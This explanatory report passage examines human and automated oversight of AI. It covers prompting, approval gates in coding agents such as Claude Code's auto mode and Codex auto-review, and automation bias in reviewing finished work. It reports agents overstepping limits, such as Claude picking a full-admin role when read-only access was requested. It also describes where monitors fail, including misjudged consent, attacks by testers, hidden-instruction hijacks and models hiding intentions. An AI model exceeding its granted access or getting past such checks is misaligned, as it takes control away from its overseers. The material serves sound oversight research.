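The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues had the prompt written for them, and they came close to the model's own score. That fits the idea that poor prompting held back the doctors in 2024. However, the new system also compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed, which might have helped just as much. The researchers also noticed that when doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, the model's output showed signs of bias towards those answers, even though it had instructions to form an independent view first. What a person adds to a prompt can therefore make the model less useful as a second opinion.

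Prompting can't explain all of the lost accuracy, because participants in the kidney trial did no prompting and still finished 20 points behind GPT-5. In 178 responses, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the participant switched to the correct diagnosis in only 85.

Only the students did better than the model. They led by six answers out of 102, on three cases, which is weak evidence that people add something. In one of those cases, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, using the model lowered the share of students with the correct diagnosis from 73.5% to 52.9%, because it usually suggested the juvenile form of the disease. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile form and kept their correct answer.

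Written cases also make the model look better than it would with real patients, because someone has already gathered the facts. A 2026 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 real patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinician had help from a model and 2.0% of the rest, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial had no group treated by the model alone.

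### Having software write the prompt

If people write poor prompts, software can try to write better ones. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method that needs only a set of practice tasks and a way to score the results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes each round as follows.

1. The program picks a prompt from a pool, choosing among those that do best on at least some of the validation tasks.
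2. It runs the AI system with that prompt on a small batch of training tasks.
3. A language model reads the full record of those runs, with feedback on each task, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The program tests the revision on the batch and, if the score improves, on the whole validation set.
5. It adds the improved prompt to the pool.

The program picks candidates task by task, so a prompt that handles one unusual kind of problem well can be kept despite a poor average score, and later prompts can build on it. At the end, the program selects the prompt with the best validation score.

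*GEPA* reports that its automatic prompt optimiser beat the leading earlier one by over 10%, but the gains over prompts that people have worked on are smaller. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), the optimiser started from hand-written prompts for a model that reviews another model's tool use, and raised its two accuracy scores by 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points. The new prompts were about four and a half times as long. Giummarra and colleagues found in a pilot that neither of the two optimisers they tried improved on a hand-tuned prompt.

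Automatic prompt optimizers improved accuracy more when they started from a bare one-line prompt. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, GEPA, one such optimizer, raised one model's accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% and another's from 85.2% to 90.8%. It helped neither model on questions that require combining facts from several passages.

Small gains can also be due to chance. If a program tries *k* prompts on *n* tasks and keeps the best, that prompt will usually score higher than the original even when none of the prompts is actually better. Giummarra and colleagues estimate this illusory gain as roughly σ√(2 ln *k*)/√*n*, where σ measures how much the difference between two prompts' scores varies from task to task. For one run on the fact-combining questions, with nine prompts and 100 tasks, the formula gives 3.8 points. The best prompt gained 1.3 points in validation and lost 0.8 on new questions.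 For the matching mathematics run, the formula gives 3.4 points. The best prompt gained 6.0 and kept most of that gain on new problems.

An optimised prompt may also suit only the model it was tuned on. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tuned a prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2, where it scored 100% on algebra against 97% for the best hand-written one. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hand-written prompt beat the tuned prompt on both of the study's tests. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots deal with people in everyday situations, found that optimisation helped a model that often failed to speak its replies aloud but did not help one that already used its tools properly.

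All these methods supply wording and any general lessons from the practice tasks. They can't supply a patient's symptoms or a customer's wishes. A person also provides the methods' goal, in the form of the score.

### Standing instructions and help along the way

Developers often try to supply facts and preferences once, in a context file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. The evidence that this works is mixed. Lulla and colleagues cite one study that linked these files to shorter running times and less text from the agent, and another that found no improvement in task success while the cost of running the model rose by more than 20%. The files may have failed to help because they repeat what the agent could have found in the code, which gives it more to read but no new information. A file that records the accountant's phone call should help more than one that lists the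 project's folders, but neither result, as Lulla and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes between the two kinds of file.

People can also help after the work has begun. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several systems that performed better when a person could correct the plan or take over the browser than when the agent worked alone. One of those studies found the benefit with both real and simulated users. This is the clearest evidence that a person's input can raise accuracy. Someone who sees a half-finished result can supply a fact or preference that the first prompt lacked.

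Help of this kind is still unreliable. The twelve technology employees asked the browser agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could step in whenever they liked, but ten of the twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. The study didn't run the agent alone on the same tasks, so the participants may have prevented other mistakes.

### Mathematics from a single prompt

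OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows how little prompting some work needs. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). This produced 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026), which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers that contained a sign error.

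Mathematics suits this approach because a well-posed problem already contains most of what a person would otherwise have to supply. The problem statement is the goal. The facts are in published work that a model can learn or look up, so it doesn't have to draw them out of someone, as it would with a patient's symptoms. A proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and a failed attempt harms no one, so nobody has to approve each step.

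Failed attempts also do little harm in mathematics. The model made reported progress on only about 9% of the problems, which would be a terrible record for a doctor but is a remarkable one for a mathematician, provided someone or something can pick out the successes. A computer can do that for the papers with proof code, but people still have to read the arguments in the rest. People's preferences also matter at the start, when they decide which problems are worth solving.

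Some participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues had to arrange a group dinner. A program could check that the bill stays within budget, that the restaurant takes separate payments and that everyone sits at one table. These requirements are as definite as a theorem, so a system could work on them unattended. But hundreds of dinners might meet these requirements, and no proof can show which one the friends would enjoy. The friends would have to tell the system, and they might not know until they had seen the menu.

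## Approving an agent's actions: people and automated checks compared

A developer who no longer writes the prompts can still control an agent by approving its actions one at a time. In a coding agent such as Claude Code, a permission prompt shows a command before it runs, and the developer allows it, refuses it, or turns off the prompt for commands of that kind. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because nothing happens until the developer answers.

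How much an approval gate protects anyone depends on the reviewer's detection rate and false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer can stop every dangerous action by refusing everything, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything.

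### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign of approval fatigue, with many users approving prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers have stopped paying attention, because when most requests are harmless, careful and careless reviewers both approve nearly all of them. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines, which is more than people approve, but that rate alone doesn't show that it reviews carelessly.

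Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, against 3% of individual commands. So people do push back when something seems worth reading. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer might reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a request to run the tests leaves little room for preference, so some of the gap would remain even if everyone read every command.

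The ways people avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

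Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way. Of these, 70% often did so for at least one type, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one, and the gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. The percentages may not hold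 for developers in general because they are self-reports from volunteers, but the same people reported how they reviewed both code and actions.

Approval prompts often lack information the reviewer needs, so attention may not be the only problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but gave little idea of its effect on the files. A short command that runs a script, for example, doesn't show what the script does, however carefully a developer reads it.

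In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people's responses to approval requests depend on the action's risk, whether it fits the task, how familiar they are with the agent and where the agent is running. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A program that learned from the approvals of a tired developer would wrongly treat them as lasting permission for similar commands.

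### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic launched it in March 2026, describing it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview and recommending that users run it in isolated environments. In August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. By November it was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although sessions started by other programs and those configured for US health-privacy law still begin with manual approval.

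Many actions never reach the check, which is a language model with a fixed set of criteria. The agent can read and search files freely because this changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because the developer can review and undo those edits. Claude Code also follows narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter, but it ignores rules broad enough to permit any command. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project generally go to the check.

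The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs at once. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only the few that look suspicious need the slower reasoning.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, and very little else. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the model's decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate program screens that material before the agent reads it. When Anthropic put the removed text back, the model was worse at catching actions that went too far. When it removed the user's messages as well as the other text, the model caught more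 of these actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The check treats the user's messages as the source of permission and counts whatever the agent decided by itself as unauthorised. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check blocked the action because it exceeded the request. The agent receives the reason for a block and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, a person makes the decision instead. If a script started the session and nobody is there to ask, the program ends the run.

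### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic first measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. At that rate, an agent that takes a few hundred actions a day would be wrongly blocked perhaps once a day, and it can usually work around the block without involving anyone.

Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The set included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the test doesn't measure how well the check catches overstepping that nobody noticed.

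The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because constant interruptions would bring back the fatigue that the check was meant to relieve. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

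Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the check replaces. The check is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. In March the company had no figures for how many people read commands that carefully, or how well they did.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published such figures in August. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic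 then ran the same commands through the automated check.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | The check stopped it | The check allowed it | Total |
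|---|---|---|---|
| **The tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is six more than the automated check alone, a gain of about half a percentage point, and 800 more than a person alone.

Adding a person helps even less than the testers' low detection rate would suggest. If their successes had been unrelated to the automated check's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16, but they caught six. A second reviewer is most useful when it notices different things from the first, and here the commands the model missed were also harder than usual for people to catch. Some commands may look innocent to anyone who has only the text to go on. The difference between six and 16 is larger than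 chance would normally produce in 1,053 independent trials. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two deceptive ones could account for the difference.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts faster from the start.

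Fatigue within the session also explains few of the misses. If the testers had done as well throughout a session as they did early on, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. That accounts for 36 of the 910 they approved, so shorter sessions and more breaks wouldn't have helped much. They may have missed the rest because they had learned to ignore such prompts in their ordinary work, or because they never considered reading them part of the job.

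### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic ran this experiment and sells the product that performed best in it. It benefits when people let agents run for longer, and in its announcement it also credits auto mode with higher output. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, still accepted the main conclusion in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps wouldn't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

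The testers were not working on their own projects, and any who believed the test environment contained nothing of value had little reason to protect it. Approving a destructive command there might even have been sensible. This probably made people look like worse reviewers than they are, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Whether real stakes lead to closer review is also unclear. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

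More basically, the experiment doesn't report false-alarm rates for either the people or the automated check. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that the check wasn't blocking everything, but it came from an earlier version and different data. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which should suit a model built to recognise dangerous commands. Many of the failures that worry developers involve ordinary commands that go beyond what they wanted.

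These doubts affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Even if the artificial setting had cut people's detection rate to a quarter of its normal level, the normal rate would be about 54%, still well below 89%.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, though this evidence is weaker. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested (at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database) appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

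However, users had chosen their own mode, and in March the company had told them not to treat auto mode as a replacement for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice put their most dangerous work in the manual group. Users' experience could also have skewed the comparison, since Anthropic's usage data, as summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, indicate that experienced users give the agent more freedom than beginners do.

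The grading model may have shared the check's errors. It had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, the judgement the check most often got wrong in March. If the grader inferred consent too readily in the same cases, it would have counted the check's mistakes as actions the user wanted. Having people grade a sample of sessions would help to settle this, as would assigning users to a mode at random.

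### How people did in other experiments

People did much better in the closest thing to an independent replication. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 served the goals it had been given and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the goals.

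In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions. Their scenarios include actions that look harmless alone but break a rule the user set earlier. In one, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor an unremarkably named file that contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

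People stopped 45% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt with a short description. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. People stopped 76% with a fourth display, which combined the same facts as the log into one statement of what the action would do. The increase from 68% to 76% could be due to chance, but the difference between the ordinary prompt and the fuller displays is large.

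| Who decided | How common the bad requests were | Bad requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | One planted in a session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

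The "bad" requests differ from row to row. Some of Yan's were arguably helpful, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant make. The professional testers did far worse, even though a clearly dangerous command should be easier to reject than a call like that.

One plausible reason is that bad requests were common in the two academic studies and rare in Anthropic's. Participants who have just seen several suspicious requests have a reason to examine the next one, and they have little time to get bored when they make only 12 or 18 decisions. No experiment has varied the frequency alone, so this is a guess. If it is right, everyday use is closer to Anthropic's experiment than to the others, since many real sessions contain nothing dangerous.

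Better prompts slow people down. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the fullest one, which also led to more refusals of legitimate requests. Half a minute is reasonable before sending a file to an auditor but would be intolerable before each of several hundred commands, so something else has to reduce the number of requests before a prompt this detailed is practical.

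The monitoring program that compiles the record of events behind the display can also use it to block actions automatically. In a separate test without human reviewers, the program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A program that can assemble the evidence well enough for a person to judge may also be able to make many of the judgements itself.

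### Other tests of the automated checks

The check is much less reliable when the user's instructions leave room for interpretation. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the first release of auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was deliberately left vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues emphasize that this was a stress test with a different workload from Anthropic's, so it doesn't contradict the 17%. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

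Anthropic has since revised the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it for two weeks with synthetic cases and passed the successful ones to Anthropic, which used them to improve the check. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are the better guide because they indicate that the improvement wasn't limited to examples Anthropic already had.

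Another result from the August announcement is only weak evidence that auto mode's permission check works. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents through instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, but attempts against the same models with no permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Almost all the resistance came from the models themselves, which left the check few attacks to block.

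OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had a similar feature since April 2026. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit within one folder and run local commands without asking. When it needs to go beyond that area, a second agent decides whether it may. According to OpenAI's documentation, the feature changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox's limits the same.

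*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval, because the sandbox limits what an action can damage. The other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. People therefore answered three prompts instead of the 720 they would once have answered.

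OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping, close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, although each company chose its own test. It also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, which is some evidence that it raises few false alarms, assuming the users were right. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their testers misled the reviewer, that it doesn't guarantee security, and that it isn't a defence against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

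### When the check hands a decision back

Both companies' systems return some decisions to a person. This is meant to combine a program's ability to keep checking actions without tiring with the judgement of someone who has only a few cases to consider. Yan's study tested a version of this with a second group of 44 participants. A model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants therefore saw fewer prompts and should have refused most of them.

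They blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the people who had to decide about every action. The prompts described the action neutrally and gave no warning, which may be why seeing a higher proportion of bad requests didn't help. A prompt that explained why the model had flagged the action might work better, but it might also encourage people to refuse whatever the model flagged, adding little judgement of their own.

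In the figures from the 1,053 testers, the check and the person together stop 943 commands if either can block one. If the person can overrule the check, and approves flagged commands as readily as the testers approved unflagged ones, they stop only the 137 that both rejected. People would presumably be more careful with flagged commands, but any system that lets a person override a block risks letting through some of the commands the check caught.

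Having people set rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. Yan's third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much the arrangement protected them.

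### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, had argued against permission prompts before Anthropic published its experiment. He told The Register in June 2026 that human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He compared the reviewer to an emergency-room nurse who runs to every alarm on the first day, responds less after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency. He said people approving an agent's actions would likewise do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

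The results from Anthropic's testers support Brandwine's conclusion but don't quite fit the story of the nurse, who starts out believing that alarms mean something. The testers did poorly from the beginning, stopping only about one dangerous command in six.

Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee, and that employee remains responsible for any outage the agent causes. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which the system narrows further for each task. These rules and permissions can prevent harm directly. Holding the employee responsible gives them a reason to be careful when deploying the agent, but it can't stop a command that is already running.

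Amazon, Brandwine's employer, also has something to gain. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, notes that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run many more agents if nobody has to approve each step. Google, Microsoft and IBM have made related arguments, but they sell AI too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from disinterested parties would be.

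Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers after outages that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon maintained that only one incident had involved AI tools directly, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page. The new reviews are compatible with Brandwine's argument, because examining one proposed change is a very different job from approving every command that went into it.

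Anthropic similarly recommended, even while making auto mode the default, that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Although the company had just reported a human detection rate of 13.6%, this advice makes sense if the person treats the review as the task, knows what the command could destroy, and has a handful of decisions to make instead of hundreds. However, manual approval in Claude Code replaces the automated check, so a developer who switches modes and then clicks through the prompts as usual gives up the better form of review.

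## Reviewing finished work: how often people catch the errors

A developer who has stopped approving individual commands can still read the finished code before it goes live. Reviewing finished work usually involves fewer and larger decisions than approving actions, with more time for each. But a reviewer can accept wrong work or reject correct work, and rejecting correct work can do enough damage to make the review worse than no review.

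### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and a person reviews every answer. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the reviewer's false alarm rate. Assume that every rejection flips the answer, making a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

The reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of the AI's errors and overturns a share *f* of its correct answers. The error rate after review is therefore

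*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review helps only if the errors it removes, *ed*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is

*e* > *f*/(*d* + *f*).

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) found that people checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than 18.5% of the time (0.10/0.54). If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, the reviewer corrects 44 of them but makes 90 of the 900 correct answers wrong, which leaves 146 errors.

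| AI's error rate | Error rate after review (*d* = 44%, *f* = 10%) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 23.8% |
| 50% | 33.0% |

The same reviewer does more harm as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 44% of errors must reject no more than about one correct answer in 225 to break even. Real reviewers may come closer to that rate than the table implies, since people who rarely see a mistake probably reject fewer answers overall, but they would then also catch a smaller share of the errors.

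The formula applies most directly to diagnoses, loan decisions and other choices between two options, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other. By contrast, a developer who wrongly rejects a correct fix sends it back to the agent, which takes time but doesn't necessarily create a bug.

It also treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrong answer that gets through does *k* times as much harm as a correct answer that the reviewer makes wrong, review reduces total harm when *e* > *f*/(*kd* + *f*). For example, when an AI wrongly calls a cancer scan clear, missing the error leaves a cancer undetected, while overruling a correct "clear" result causes an unnecessary follow-up. If the missed cancer is ten times as bad, the threshold falls from 18.5% to 2.2%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, review then cuts total harm by 35%, even though it raises the number of errors from 100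 to 146.

When the AI has called a scan suspicious, accepting a wrong answer leads to an unnecessary follow-up, while overruling a correct one sends a patient with cancer home, so the threshold rises to 69%. A hospital with this reviewer should therefore let them add patients to the AI's follow-up list but be much more reluctant to let them remove anyone.

### Experts and planted errors

EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from one to five on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Dong and colleagues asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, along with a warning that the AI could be wrong, and rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had secretly replaced some scores with wrong ones at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to use in the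 analysis.

The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Four points is the difference between the best and worst possible scores.

The experts also seldom revised their own scores, changing 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. That can be reasonable, because the experts had already scored the videos independently, and someone who spots a bad AI score has good reason to keep their own. But they revised slightly less often when the AI's score was sound and could have helped them.

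The AI's genuine scores were two or more points off in 6 of 86 cases (7%). If each rejection had flipped a yes-or-no verdict, experts with these rates would have raised the error rate to about 13%. The 7% may be too low, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments.

Those comments seemed to help the experts. Their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's real assessments, although the gain was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against only the experts' own unaided scores. No group scored the videos twice without the AI, so some of the gain could be due to practice. The AI also caught an error in a biology video that placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

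### Doctors with a failing AI

The planted errors in EduPanel were scattered among sound scores. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether people notice when a whole system breaks down. The researchers describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

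Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers set the recommendations to be correct in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the heartbeat from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

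Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since the questions were yes-or-no, the results can be compared with the formula. In the first block, the AI was wrong in 10% of cases and the participants in 19%, so their involvement nearly doubled the errors. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI. If their detection and false alarm rates stayed constant, which they may not have, their threshold lay between AI error rates of 10% and 40%.

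In the last block, 58% accuracy means participants rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations. Someone who tossed a coin would have scored about 50%.

Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. The system had gone from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases. A real malfunction might be much more gradual, and the doctor would also be seeing patients.

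The experiment also tested a common proposal for preventing automation bias, which is to make people judge first. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. In theory, someone who has already formed a view will treat the AI's answer as new evidence instead of a starting point.

Judging first didn't help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The first group's initial answers had not become less accurate over the session, so these participants were often abandoning correct answers. Their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the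 system.

With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it's a good reason not to rely on judging first as a safeguard. The first answers might be more useful if someone else saw them. Dong and colleagues suggest treating an expert's disagreement with the AI as a signal for further review. A hospital could send such cases to a second doctor instead of asking the first to reconsider.

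Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should either do better than the AI alone, or do no worse than the person would without the AI. The participants failed to beat the AI in the first block, and in the other three they were less accurate than people working without it. The first criterion matters to a hospital that could run the AI unsupervised, and the second to one that would otherwise rely on the doctor. Failing the second is particularly bad when the doctor is supposed to catch errors if the AI breaks down.

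### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

An earlier experiment found larger effects among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

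| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | AI error rate above which their review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 28% |

The last column applies the formula from the start of this section to the averages that Dratsch and colleagues report. When the AI's suggestion was correct, a radiologist could give a wrong rating only by rejecting it, so the false alarm rate is roughly 20%. By this calculation, the least experienced radiologists would improve on an AI only if it was wrong about half the time.

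These thresholds are probably too high, because a rating one category away from the correct one counts as an error even when the difference matters little medically. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult mammograms unaided.

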